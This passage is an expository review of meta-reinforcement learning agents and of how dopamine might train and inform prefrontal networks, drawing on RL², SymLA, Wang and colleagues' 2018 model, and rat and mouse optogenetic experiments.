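To test the idea, Alver and Precup built a comparison agent that could not learn within a session. They cleared its hidden state after every episode but, from the second episode on, gave it a label identifying its task. In two tasks, this label worked as well as the ordinary agent's memory of its rewards. In a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both agents chose at random once and then chose the rewarding arm, earning 9.5 points out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched on the first run and went straight to the goal on the second.

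The experiment shows that a belief about the task would be enough to explain the behaviour. In both environments, though, a single observation identifies the task, so the belief only has to jump from one half to certainty. The experiment doesn't test gradual changes, such as from 0.75 to 0.9, and it compares behaviour without examining the activations.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had already examined the internal states of such agents. In four bandits and ten prediction tasks, trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayesian agents. The researchers then trained another network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right actions. Translating from the recurrent network to the Bayesian agent worked very well. The reverse was less accurate,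 probably because the networks keep details that a Bayesian agent discards. In the button game, for example, m is 1 both after a single point and after two points and a miss, but a recurrent network may end up in a different hidden state in each case.

Decoding a belief from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that belief. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks had states that translated well into Bayesian ones for bandits. A large random network tends to reach a different state for every history, and a flexible enough decoder can map those states to beliefs. The match in actions after translation is better evidence.

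*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025), the latest test of this account, compared RL² with optimal agents in a wider range of tasks. RL² came close to the best possible return in most of them, but its internal states again differed from the most compact belief states. In two of the harder tasks, its behaviour also fell short of optimal. The hidden state can therefore largely serve as a belief state, but it doesn't represent the belief as compactly. Some newer designs make the belief explicit for this reason. For example, *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the policy separate summaries of its estimate and its uncertainty.

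The belief account also explains some of RL²'s failures. Alver and Precup point out that RL² does badly when rewards are rare, since the agent then has little evidence about its task. It also does badly on tasks unlike those in training. In one earlier experiment, an agent that had learned to steer a simulated ant forwards could not make it go backwards when the task required that.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that none of this should surprise anyone who knows the theory. He was responding to excitement over a 2018 neuroscience model with the same design. In a bandit task, the buttons look the same whatever their odds of reward, so the best policy must depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one, so a successful agent will change its choices as rewards come in, even though its weights are fixed. Shah accepts that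 this can be called learning, but thinks it is equally correct to call it acting on observations. He objects to treating it as a discovery about the network's internal workings, because good scores in a bandit task don't show whether the weights contain anything like a search procedure.

The argument seems right about the behaviour. Duan and colleagues had written that the agent must act according to its belief about which task it is in. The second premise has limits, since training fell short in the 50-armed bandit and in Kuo's harder tasks. Experiments like Mikulik's are still needed to show how a network stores its evidence. But if the last reward is just one more observation, we don't need to suppose that the agent responds to it in any special way.

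### Would another signal do?

If reward serves only as evidence here, then any signal with the same evidence should serve as well, provided that the network trains with it. Suppose that the designer reverses the code, so that the network receives c = 0 after a point and c = 1 after a miss. The update becomes

m ← m + a · (1 − 2c)

which gives the same value of m as before. Training would only have to settle on the opposite sign for one input. The outer loop still counts points in the usual way, and the agent earns just as many.

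The input doesn't have to be the reward. Suppose a lamp replaces it, and whatever the agent presses, the lamp shows green with probability 0.75 when left is the better arm and 0.25 when right is. A green light multiplies the odds that left is better by 3, and any other light divides them by 3. Each round then provides exactly as much evidence as a payout did, so the best policy earns the same average return, even though the agent never receives any sign of whether it has just won a point.

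One of Wang's experiments comes close to such a recoding. The agent gets five presses on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives 5 points and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the 5-point arm, so 0.2 means the second arm. On the first press, the eleventh arm has the lowest average reward, 0.55 points against 1.4 for any other. But an agent that presses it once and then uses the code earns 20.55 points on average, while one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the 5-point arm earns 11. The trained agent pressed the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the correct arm.

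After a payout of 0.1, this agent chooses the first arm, and after a payout of 0.9, it chooses the ninth. The larger payout has no stronger effect on its choice. The researchers gave each possible payout its own input line so that the input format would not mark any payout as larger than another.

Recoding can still affect how easily a network learns. Kuo and colleagues used the same payouts but supplied them as ordinary numbers. Their RL² agent learned to press the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained. The two formats carry the same information in principle, but the agent had more trouble learning to use the ordinary numbers.

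Reward can make the agent abandon the choice that led to it. In another of Wang's tasks, the agent first chooses between two options. Each usually leads to a different place, but 25% of the time it leads to the other option's usual place. One place gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. When an unusual outcome took the trained agent to a place where it was rewarded, it tended to switch options on the next round, because the other option was the more reliable way back. This makes sense if the reward is evidence about the places. An input that strengthened the last action would make the agent more likely to repeat its first choice.

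Kuo and colleagues also built an agent in which the network that receives rewards as input is not trained to obtain them. This network takes the history as input, including rewards, and learns only to predict the next reward and observation. It passes a compact belief to a second network, which chooses the action and is the only part trained by the policy gradient. The agent matched RL² in the easier tasks and did better in the harder ones, including the bandit with the informative arm. Training the first network with the policy gradient as well did not clearly improve its beliefs.

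However, the reversed code doesn't by itself rule out motivation, because a signal's effect depends on what receives it. If a fall in dopamine made an animal act sooner, dopamine would still be a motivational signal, but with the opposite sign. Likewise, a network trained on the reversed code might learn to press harder after a 0. Such a test shows that training determines the meaning of the input, but it doesn't show what that meaning will be.

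The bandit tasks can't settle that either, because the agent makes one press per round and can't press harder or decline. In the mazes, the agent reached the goal in fewer steps after it had been rewarded once, because it had learned where the goal was. The experiments give no sign that reward made it quicker in any other way. So latency alone doesn't make it comparable to Berke's rats, which began trials sooner when recent trials had brought more reward.

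A better test is to train an agent where reward carries no evidence. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) trained a standard recurrent agent in a grid world where hearts always gave +1 and traps always gave −1. After it had learned to go straight for the hearts, the researchers swapped the two rewards and ran it with its weights fixed. It kept collecting hearts and received −1 for each, although its last reward was still among its inputs. It had never needed that input during training, so the penalties didn't stop it. Having a reward input therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will seek high readings on it, or even respond to them.

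### Reward sent to every unit

Kirsch and colleagues wanted to prevent this failure. They attribute it to the flexibility of a standard recurrent network, in which every activation has its own weights and can learn its own specialized rule. If the first arm is always better in training, the network can learn to choose it regardless of the reward. An ordinary policy-gradient learner can't start with such a preference, because it applies the same update rule to every weight and has no built-in way to tell the arms apart.

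Their alternative is called SymLA, for symmetric learning agents. Picture a simple network with a connection from every input to every action. SymLA replaces each connection with a small recurrent network of its own, and all these units share one set of weights θ. The unit between input a and action b has a hidden state h(a, b), which it updates at each step:

h(a, b) ← f( h(a, b), message from input a, message from action b, last reward; θ )

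The full version also passes the units' recent messages back to them. The message from the input side carries the current observation, and the message from the action side indicates whether the agent has just taken action b. Every unit receives the same last reward. The hidden states serve the same role as the weights in an ordinary network, and θ is the rule for updating these states.

Training changes only θ. The researchers make many slightly altered copies of it, run each for a whole session, and move θ towards the copies that earned more reward. At test time θ stays fixed, and learning happens through changes in the hidden states. All units follow the same rule, so they differ only in their random starting states and in what has happened to them since. The designer can add units for new inputs or actions without adding weights.

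On Wang's two-armed bandits, where both arms are equally likely to be the better one, SymLA did about as well as a standard recurrent agent. Its advantage appeared when the test differed from training:

- **New numbers of arms.** An agent trained with 8 arms lost about 17 points over 100 presses when tested with 12, the same as an agent trained with 12. A standard recurrent agent can't take this test at all, since its number of outputs is fixed. Training with only two arms led to a specialized solution that transferred poorly to more.
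- **Shuffled inputs and actions.** In three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers changed the order of the sensor readings and the actions. SymLA worked out the new order and performed as well as before. The standard agent failed.
- **Swapped rewards.** SymLA began the heart-and-trap game with a return near zero and gradually learned which object to collect. It did the same after the swap.
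- **A different environment.** After training only in a grid world, SymLA could improve at balancing the pole, while the standard agent could not.

These results come from three training runs per condition. SymLA is more flexible than the standard agent, but it has to learn in every session that hearts are good, whereas the standard agent has already learned this before the session starts. SymLA also needs about 256 times as much computation as a standard network if it has one unit for each of that network's weights.

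A single reward signal that reaches every unit resembles a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that acts on many cells at once and changes how they respond to other signals. The closest parallel is with dopamine's role in changing connections in the striatum, where the changes depend on dopamine and on activity at both ends of the connection. Similarly, a SymLA unit combines a message from the input side, a message from the action side and the shared reward signal, and the result alters how it passes on later inputs. This change occurs in SymLA's activations while its trained weights stay fixed, but it is still a form of learning from experience.

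The parallel with dopamine's effect on motivation is much weaker. The signal in SymLA is the last reward, and any expectation of reward would have to arise in the units themselves. The way SymLA chooses actions is another obstacle. It gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With scores of 2 and 1, the first action has a probability of 73%, and this would not change if a burst of reward raised both scores by 1. Doubling both scores would raise the probability to 88%, but this would only make the first action more likely, not faster or stronger.

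SymLA has no built-in way for reward to make it more ready to act in general. Such readiness could show up if one of the actions were to do nothing and reward raised the scores of all the others relative to it. But SymLA's rule treats every action alike at the start of a session, so it cannot favour acting over waiting until experience has distinguished them. This same symmetry makes SymLA a more general learner.

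Sending the reward to every unit made SymLA better at learning from rewards, but when the rewards were swapped, it still had to collect hearts and traps and receive the new rewards before it could change its preference. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, by contrast, Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted the salt again.

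## The model of prefrontal cortex as a learner trained by dopamine

The recurrent agents of 2016 led to a theory of the brain, which Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five colleagues presented in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They proposed that dopamine drives the outer loop and that the inner loop runs in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with planning and short-term memory. This model prompted Shah's remarks. One version of it sends the same dopamine-like signal to both the learning rule and the network's input, so it matches dopamine's two roles in animals more closely than the 2016 agents do.

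### Findings that strained the older model

On the standard account, an animal repeats a choice that turned out better than expected because dopamine has strengthened the connections behind that choice.

Wang and colleagues point to recordings that fit this account badly. Cells in the prefrontal cortex encode the expected value of actions and objects, along with the animal's recent choices and rewards. Together these signals look like a complete reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in neural activity, alongside the one that works by changing connections. Dopamine responses also reflect knowledge of the task, since a cue can start to trigger a dopamine burst before the animal has experienced what that cue now brings. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that dopamine handles model-free learning, which favours actions that were rewarded before, while the prefrontal cortex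 handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works.

Timing is another difficulty for the standard account, which needs a brief burst of dopamine to change connections fast enough to affect a choice a few seconds later. In supplementary notes, the researchers say they knew of no evidence that a rise in dopamine lasting less than a minute could change connections much.

### Three premises and a second algorithm

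The theory starts from three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the deeper structures it connects to, including parts of the striatum. The network receives sensory information, its last action and its last reward. It produces actions and an estimate of value.
2. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the network's connections by a model-free method.
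3. Animals face a series of related tasks, so they must keep working out which version of a task they are in.

Other researchers had proposed each of these. The new claim is that together they are enough to produce a second learning algorithm, by the same process as in RL². Because the better option differs from task to task, dopamine gradually shapes the connections so that the network tracks recent rewards and acts on them. The network can then adapt to a new task through its activity alone.

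The simulated network was small, with 48 recurrent units in most simulations. Its learned gates control what enters the memory, how long it stays and what leaves. The researchers trained the network with an actor-critic method and froze the weights for every test. They looked only for the same broad patterns as in animal data and did not tune the model to match the data. Such a match is weaker evidence than a close numerical fit, but this approach left them less room to get the result by adjusting parameters.

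### Remembering rewards and adjusting the pace of learning

The first simulation concerns monkeys that chose between two targets by looking at one of them, for a chance of juice. In the version that Wang and colleagues simulated, a target becomes more likely to pay the longer the animal ignores it:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

Here p₀ is the target's baseline probability and n is the number of trials since the animal last chose it. Suppose the baselines are 0.4 and 0.1. The poorer target's probability rises to 0.19 when n is 1 and to 0.41 when n is 4, so an occasional visit is worthwhile. Monkeys divide their choices in such tasks roughly in proportion to what each target yields. The frozen network did the same, even with baselines absent from its training. Its units also encoded the quantities that other researchers had found in prefrontal cells: the last choice, the last reward, the combination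 of the two and the current value of the options.

The second simulation is about how quickly a learner should revise its estimates. A standard rule moves a value estimate V part of the way towards each new reward:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and a reward of 1 arrives, a rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. A high rate helps when the odds change often, because old results soon become irrelevant, but it makes the learner overreact to luck when the odds are stable. Behrens and colleagues had found that people playing a two-option game used a higher rate in volatile periods, and that activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex varied with the volatility.

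Wang and colleagues trained their network on 40,000 sessions of varying volatility, then tested it on sessions of 200 trials, half with stable odds of 75 to 25 and half with odds of 80 to 20 that swapped sides every 25 trials. The learning rate they estimated from the network's choices rose in the volatile half, as it does in people. About 37% of the units tracked the volatility. When the researchers reduced the activity of the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly, so these units helped set its learning rate.

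The outer loop trained this network with a learning rate of 0.00005, and the rates within a session were orders of magnitude larger. Wang and colleagues use this to illustrate that the second algorithm differs from the first. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since one scales a change in weights and the other is a fraction of a prediction error. It seems stronger evidence that the rate within a session rose and fell with the task while the weights stayed fixed.

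### Prediction errors that reflect the rules of a task

The third simulation deals with dopamine responses that the standard account has trouble explaining. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen and the monkey had to look at it. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides swapped roles without warning. Suppose the left has been giving juice, and then a look to the left brings nothing. When the right target next appears, dopamine cells respond to it as a rewarded target, even though the monkey has not yet seen what the right side now gives.

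In the model, the value estimate in the prediction error comes from the recurrent network, so it depends on the hidden state h as well as on the current picture:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ, hₜ)

The missing juice has already changed h. Before a target appears, either side is equally likely, so the expected reward is 0.5. The right target raises it to 1, and without discounting the error is 0 + 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. A learner that stored a separate value for each target would still have 0 for the right one, giving an error of −0.5. The simulated errors followed the first pattern. In the monkeys, the dopamine response to an inferred change was smaller than the response to an experienced one. This difference was much smaller in recordings from the lateral habenula, a small region that inhibits dopamine cells.

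The dual-process model of dopamine ramps relies on inferred values but does not explain how the brain arrives at them. A prefrontal network that dopamine has trained on many related tasks could supply these values. The two models do not fit together perfectly, because the dual-process model keeps inferred values separate from the striatum, whereas Wang and colleagues include parts of the striatum in their network.

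The fourth simulation again uses the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one place but sometimes to another. Like the 2016 agent, the network tended to switch its first choice when that choice had led to the less likely place and then a reward, which researchers take as a sign of model-based learning. This time Wang and colleagues also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a planner that knew the task's structure and a model-free learner, both run through the same sequence of trials. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors. The part of the model-free learner's errors that did not overlap with the planner's accounted for almost none.

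Daw and colleagues had found prediction errors like a planner's in brain scans of the human striatum. But people in that study showed a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, while the network showed only the model-based kind, so the simulation doesn't explain the model-free part. An agent can also produce this pattern of choices without planning, by inferring which place is currently more rewarding. As a stricter test, the researchers trained a network to move through 32 connected states. Each session had a new layout of rewards, which the network received as an input. It came close to the best possible score on layouts it had not seen before.

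If the theory is right, a model-free training signal can produce model-based behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that disrupting dopamine bursts while an animal first learns such a task will keep model-based behaviour from developing. They also predict that disabling the prefrontal cortex later will stop dopamine's prediction errors from reflecting knowledge of the task.

### Harlow's monkeys

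In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a well with food in it. After the monkey chose one, the experimenter shuffled the objects' positions and presented them again. Harlow replaced each pair with two new objects after six trials. At first the monkeys took several trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs they needed only one trial, whether or not their first guess had been correct.

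The fifth simulation puts Harlow's test on a simulated screen. Wang and colleagues gave their 2016 agent an early version of this task. The network received raw pixels and had to turn its gaze first to a central cross and then to one of two photographs. One photograph gave 1 point and the other took away 1 point. At test, all the photographs were new and the weights were frozen. As in 2016, successful networks needed only one trial with each new pair.

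Fourteen of 50 networks reached this level. The learning curves that the paper compares with Harlow's are averages over those 14 alone, so they show how the design performs when training succeeds. The successful networks needed thousands of sessions, far more than the monkeys, though they spent much of that time learning to keep the screen in view. To check that these networks had learned the intended rule, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on a version of the task in which the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial, and it did equally well.

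The theory requires slow changes in connections for such learning to develop. Some evidence from mice supports this. According to *IP²-RSNN* (2025), Hattori and colleagues found that blocking these changes in one part of the prefrontal cortex stopped the mice from learning faster from one context to the next.

### One signal for training and for information

In the first five simulations, the network receives reward as a plain number, separate from the error that trains it. Wang and colleagues write that any signal robustly correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, would be enough, and they do not claim that the brain has such a number. The lamp in the two-button game would also work, because it is correlated with reward.

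The paper also considers the possibility that dopamine itself supplies the prefrontal network with immediate information about how the last action turned out. Dopamine would then have two roles, since it would also change connections slowly, over many tasks. The sixth simulation tests whether one signal can do both.

The researchers replaced the reward input with the reward prediction error. They first had to divide the network in two, because the error depends on the value estimate, and the part that produces the estimate can't also take the resulting error as an input. The new design has two recurrent networks of 48 units each:

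- **The critic** receives the observation, the last action and the last reward, and estimates value.
- **The actor** receives the observation, the last action and the last prediction error, and chooses the next action.

The actor's policy is therefore

π(aₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁, δₜ₋₁, hₜ)

where h is now the actor's own hidden state. The same error δ also trains the weights. This version behaved much like the original on the tasks of the first five simulations.

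A prediction error carries less information than a reward. It is zero both when an expected reward arrives and when the agent expects nothing and gets nothing, so the actor has to interpret it using its last action and its memory. This is fairly easy in the task that Wang and colleagues chose next.

### Overriding dopamine in rats and in the model

In *Overriding phasic dopamine signals redirects action selection during risk/reward decision making* (Stopper, Tse and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between a safe lever, which always gave a small reward, and a risky lever, which gave a large reward or nothing. *Optogenetic Dissection of Temporal Dynamics of Amygdala-Striatal Interplay during Risk/Reward Decision Making* (Bercovici, Princz-Lebel and colleagues, 2018), a later study from the same laboratory, describes a similar task in more detail. The safe lever gave one pellet. The risky lever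 gave four pellets on 50% of presses in the first half of a session and on 12.5% in the second, so its average reward per press fell from 2 pellets to half a pellet. Rats chose the risky lever less often after its odds fell.

Stopper and colleagues interfered with dopamine just as a rat learned the outcome of its choice. To suppress a burst, they briefly stimulated the lateral habenula or a relay through which it inhibits dopamine cells. To override the dip that follows a disappointment, they stimulated the midbrain area that contains the dopamine cells. Wang and colleagues imitated this by subtracting from or adding to the actor's error input.

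| Outcome | Intervention in rats | Change to the actor's input | Choice of the risky lever, in rats and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky lever pays | Suppress the dopamine burst | Subtract 4 | Falls |
| Safe lever pays | Suppress the dopamine burst | Subtract 1 | Rises |
| Risky lever gives nothing | Override the dopamine dip | Add 1 | Rises |

The researchers had trained the model for nearly 67,000 sessions with ordinary errors. The risky lever's chance of reward was fixed within each session at either 50% or 12.5%. The agent had to press each lever five times and then had 20 free choices. The researchers froze the weights during the interventions, so the altered errors could change choices only through the actor's activity.

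The first intervention works because reward is added to the other terms in the prediction error. Subtracting 4 from the error after a win, which has a payout of 4, therefore gives the actor the input it would have received after a loss, which has a payout of 0.

We can calculate how much this should matter to an ideal player who starts out treating the two win rates as equally likely. A win is four times as likely at 50% as at 12.5%, so it multiplies the odds of a good session by 4. A loss multiplies them by 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57. If the five forced presses of the risky lever bring two wins and three losses, the odds of a good session become about 3 to 1, and the next risky press is worth about 1.6 pellets on average, compared with 1 for the safe lever. If the two wins register as losses, the odds become about 1 to 16 and the expected payout falls to about 0.6, so the player should choose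 the safe lever despite having received the same pellets.

The third intervention is harder to interpret this way because adding 1 after a loss corresponds to a payout of one pellet from the risky lever, which never happened in training. The network evidently treated that payout as better than a loss, but its training didn't determine how much better.

### What the simulation adds to the rat experiment

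On the standard account, the rats changed their preferences because the stimulation altered connections between neurons. The simulation shows that the same shifts could occur without any change in connections if dopamine signals to the prefrontal network how its last choice turned out. It cannot show which explanation is correct for the rats, because both predict the same choices.

Stan Floresco, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, gives an account close to the second explanation. He describes the signals as moment-by-moment feedback on whether an action is worth repeating in *Taking a risk or playing it safe is influenced by dopamine signals* (2014), a news article from VCHRI, a research institute in Vancouver. Stopper and Floresco had earlier reported, in *Lateral Habenula Manipulation Influences the Use of Outcomes to Guide Probabilistic Choice* (2012), that stimulation after a win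 on the risky lever made rats less likely to choose it again on the next trial. This is about as quickly as choices can change in this task, and such a quick change would be hard to explain if dopamine takes minutes to alter connections.

The 2012 report also describes a stimulating electrode, although Wang and colleagues call the experiment optogenetic, which would mean that it used light. The difference matters a little because an electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are near its tip. Stopper and colleagues confirmed with recordings that their stimulation suppressed dopamine bursts, but it may have had other effects.

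A larger mismatch between the rats and the model is that the simulated actor gets information about reward only from the prediction error, so a false error is bound to mislead it. A rat with suppressed dopamine still had four pellets to eat. If taste alone can signal reward to the prefrontal network, as the theory allows, the rat could have noticed that it had won, yet its preference still shifted. Perhaps the network relies more on dopamine than on taste, or perhaps dopamine was acting on connections after all. Training a model whose actor receives both signals could at least show how it would come to weigh them.

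In a summary for the website of their employer, DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick wrote that a dopamine-like reward signal also conveys information about the abstract rules of a task. That claim goes beyond most of their simulations. In the first five, information about the rules is stored in the network's weights and hidden state, and the prediction error reflects it only because the same network produces the value estimate. The error trains the weights but has no immediate effect on the network's behavior. The sixth simulation is the only one in which the error, with any information about the task it contains, reaches the part of the model that chooses.

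### Effort, speed and bodily need

Of these models, this last version comes closest to having a signal with dopamine's two roles. The error trains the weights, and it still changes behaviour when the weights are frozen. It also reflects expected reward, so when a cue signals a larger payout, the value estimate rises and the actor receives a positive error before the payout arrives. An agent that receives only its last reward would have to learn what the cue means from the cue itself. The agent computes the error with its own critic, so no operator has to supply it.

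But the actor can do very little with the signal, because its only actions in this task are to look at the centre, to the left or to the right. Each action takes one time step, and an invalid response loses it a point. The actor can't wait, hurry or press harder, so a burst of simulated dopamine can only change the probabilities of its choices. The model could explain why Berke's rats favoured a side port after a burst of dopamine when they arrived there, but not why a burst at the start of a trial brought them to the first port sooner.

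The model also has no bodily state, such as hunger, that changes how much a reward is worth. A pellet is worth one point however many the agent has already collected. If the designers supplied a hunger signal and made rewards depend on it, the critic could learn to use the signal, but it would have to learn from experience what each reward was worth in each condition. Nothing would lead the agent to approach a salt lever on the first day of a new salt deficiency, as Robinson and Berridge's rats did.

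A designer could give the actor a range of speeds and penalize effort. As with any reward input, the actor would then learn to speed up after a positive error only if doing so had increased its reward in training. Any change in vigor, like the change in levers, would occur because the signal had been informative in training.

One of Stopper and colleagues' results is harder to explain as information about an outcome, and Wang and colleagues did not simulate it. When the habenula stimulation came before a choice, rats shifted away from whichever option they usually preferred, although no outcome had just occurred. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* likewise found, in two monkeys, that stimulating the habenula while an animal considered an offer influenced its upcoming choice. These effects look more like a change in how attractive an option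 is at that moment. The model could still produce something similar, because its actor also receives prediction errors before it chooses, and a negative one might count as evidence that its prospects had worsened. Subtracting a fixed amount from the error just before each choice, with the weights frozen, would show whether it does.

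## Mouse experiments on whether dopamine carries the news of reward

In the last simulation by Wang and colleagues, the network that chooses actions gets information about how its previous action turned out only from a dopamine-like prediction error. If dopamine has this role in animals, changing it at the moment of the outcome should change what they choose next. Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and Mark Walton tested this in mice (*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, 2024). Rewards strongly affected the mice's later choices, but exciting or silencing their dopamine cells at the outcome did not.

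### A two-step task for mice

The researchers used a box with five ports in one wall. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into the central port, and then chose the port on the left or the right. Its choice made another port light up, either above or below the centre. For some mice, the left port led to the upper port on 80% of trials and the lower port on the other 20%, while the right port did the reverse. When the mouse poked the lit port, a half-second sound indicated whether water would follow. On a quarter of trials only one side port lit up, so the mouse had no choice.

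The upper port gave water on 80%, 50% or 20% of visits, and the lower port on 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively. These probabilities changed without warning but always added up to 100%, so water at the upper port was also evidence that the lower port was less likely to give water.

Training took four to six weeks, and 18 mice then completed 181,323 trials in total. After getting water at one port, they favoured the side that usually led to that port, as Wang's networks had in a similar task. Missed rewards influenced their choices much less.

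### Dopamine reflects inferred value

A mouse could do this by keeping a separate value for each port, or by inferring which port is currently the good one. Suppose it expects water on half of its visits to either port and then gets water at the upper one. If it infers which port is good, and we ignore the 50-50 periods, the upper port is now the good one with probability 0.8. The expected reward there rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and at the lower port it falls to 0.32. With separate values, the lower port would stay at 0.5, because the mouse did not visit it.

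Both strategies fitted the mice's choices, so the researchers tried to distinguish them by measuring dopamine. They recorded the activity of dopamine cells and their fibres in 12 mice and dopamine release in the other six. When a mouse had just got water at one port and the other port lit up on the next trial, its dopamine response was smaller, as inference predicts. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports similar evidence from a simpler task, in which models that infer the hidden state explain dopamine release after an outcome better than standard models do.

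A higher value for the lit port raised dopamine in the accumbens when the port lit up and lowered it when the outcome arrived. This reversal is expected of a prediction error but not of a signal that simply follows value.

### Exciting and silencing dopamine cells

For the main test, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues trained seven more mice whose dopamine cells fired in response to light, and five controls whose cells did not. On 25% of trials, they delivered five flashes of light within 200 milliseconds. In some sessions the flashes came 200 milliseconds after the mouse chose left or right, and in others with the sound that signaled the outcome.

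Stimulation just after the choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Stimulation at the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice, even though natural dopamine responses were largest at that point. If stimulation at the outcome had acted like a reward, the mice would have repeated choices that led to the usual port and switched after those that did not. The data were about 21 times more probable under the hypothesis that it had no such effect than under the hypothesis that its effect was somewhere between zero and that of real water.

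They then silenced dopamine cells for a second at a time in another seven mice, with five controls. This did not weaken the effect of rewards either, and the data favoured no effect by about 16 to 1. The light worked in both groups, since mice in the first would poke a port just to receive the flashes, and silencing made mice in the second less likely to repeat an action in a simpler task.

The evidence is strongest against stimulation at the outcome having a reward-like effect. On the researchers' scale, its effect was −0.011, compared with 0.507 for water in the original mice. It is less clear whether outcome stimulation made mice more likely to repeat their last choice regardless of what had happened. The estimate for this was 0.041, compared with 0.091 for stimulation just after the choice, and both figures are uncertain enough that they may not really differ.

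### The wait before the next trial

Stimulation at the outcome made the mice start the next trial about 50 milliseconds sooner (95% confidence interval 21 to 79). Stimulation just after the choice had no such effect, and neither did light in the controls. The lack of change in later choices is therefore not evidence against an immediate effect of dopamine on willingness to act.

The shorter wait does not prove such an effect either. The mice could not begin the next trial until at least two seconds after leaving the port, whereas extra dopamine made Berke's rats begin a trial that was already available. The mice may have stayed more motivated for a few seconds, or they may have learned that working was slightly more worthwhile.

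The recordings give some support to a motivational explanation. When recent trials had brought more water, dopamine activity was higher throughout the trial in all three recorded regions. The researchers suggest that this signal may explain why changes in dopamine affect motivation in other studies. It appeared even in midbrain cell bodies, where Berke's laboratory had found no link between firing and reward rate. The two results may be compatible, since the mouse recordings measured calcium in the cells, which can change partly independently of their firing.

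### A cortex that learns by predicting

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model with two networks to explain how rewards can change choices without dopamine's help:

- **The cortex** is a recurrent network of 16 units. At each step it receives its last action and an observation, such as "upper port lit" or "reward at upper port". It learns to predict the next observation.
- **The basal ganglia**, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, are a network with no memory of its own. It receives the current observation and the activity of the cortex. It estimates value and chooses actions, and it learns from prediction errors by an actor-critic method.

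To predict whether the upper port will give water, the model's cortex has to remember where recent rewards came from. Its activity therefore tracks which port is good, even though it isn't trained to obtain reward. The basal ganglia learn which side to choose for each pattern of cortical activity. When the researchers froze all the weights, the model still adapted its choices as the odds of reward changed. Kuo and colleagues similarly divided their artificial agent into two parts.

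Unlike the mice, the basic model learned as much from missed rewards as from water. To correct this, the researchers blanked the input to the model's cortex whenever no reward arrived. A miss then produced the same input at either port, so it provided almost no evidence about which port was good.

The researchers simulated stimulation by changing the model's basal ganglia weights as a positive prediction error would. Stimulation just after a left choice makes the model more likely to go left on the next trial. At the outcome, the latest action is a poke into the upper or lower port, so stimulation strengthens that poke and does not affect the next choice between left and right. This explanation depends on learning that credits only the latest action. A rule that also credited earlier actions would strengthen the left or right choice as well.

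### Consequences for the meta-reinforcement learning theory

These results support the idea that an expert animal adapts to new odds through activity in a recurrent network. They are evidence against dopamine being the signal that carries the last outcome to that network. If the actor in Wang's last simulation had been given this task, a false prediction error at the outcome should have misled it.

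Wang's first five simulations do not have this problem, because the sound of the outcome or the taste of the water could serve as their separate reward input.

The experiment provides less evidence about how the cortex acquires its skill. In Wang and colleagues' model, dopamine trains the prefrontal network, while in the Oxford model the cortex learns from errors in predicting observations and dopamine trains only the basal ganglia. The mice were already experts when the light came on, so their behaviour fits either kind of training.

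### Why stimulation changed choices in other studies

Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that stimulating dopamine neurons in pulses as brief as their natural response to reward was enough to reinforce an action in mice. The shortness of the flashes in the Oxford experiment is therefore unlikely to explain why they had no effect at the outcome.

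The layout of the task is a better explanation. Berke's rats made their choice and learned the outcome at the same moment, when they entered a side port, and stimulation there made them favour that side. Stimulation just after the left or right choice also made the Oxford mice favour the side they had chosen. Stopper and colleagues' rats also learned the outcome directly after pressing a lever. In such tasks, a signal that strengthens the last action has the same effect on choice as evidence that the action was rewarded. The two-step task separates strengthening from evidence, because a reward in that task can be a reason to switch actions.

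Consistently pairing stimulation with one option may matter too. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two new pictures that predicted the same reward, but only one also brought stimulation. They came to prefer that picture after about ten trials. In the Oxford task, stimulation came at random, so small effects had less chance to build up in one direction.

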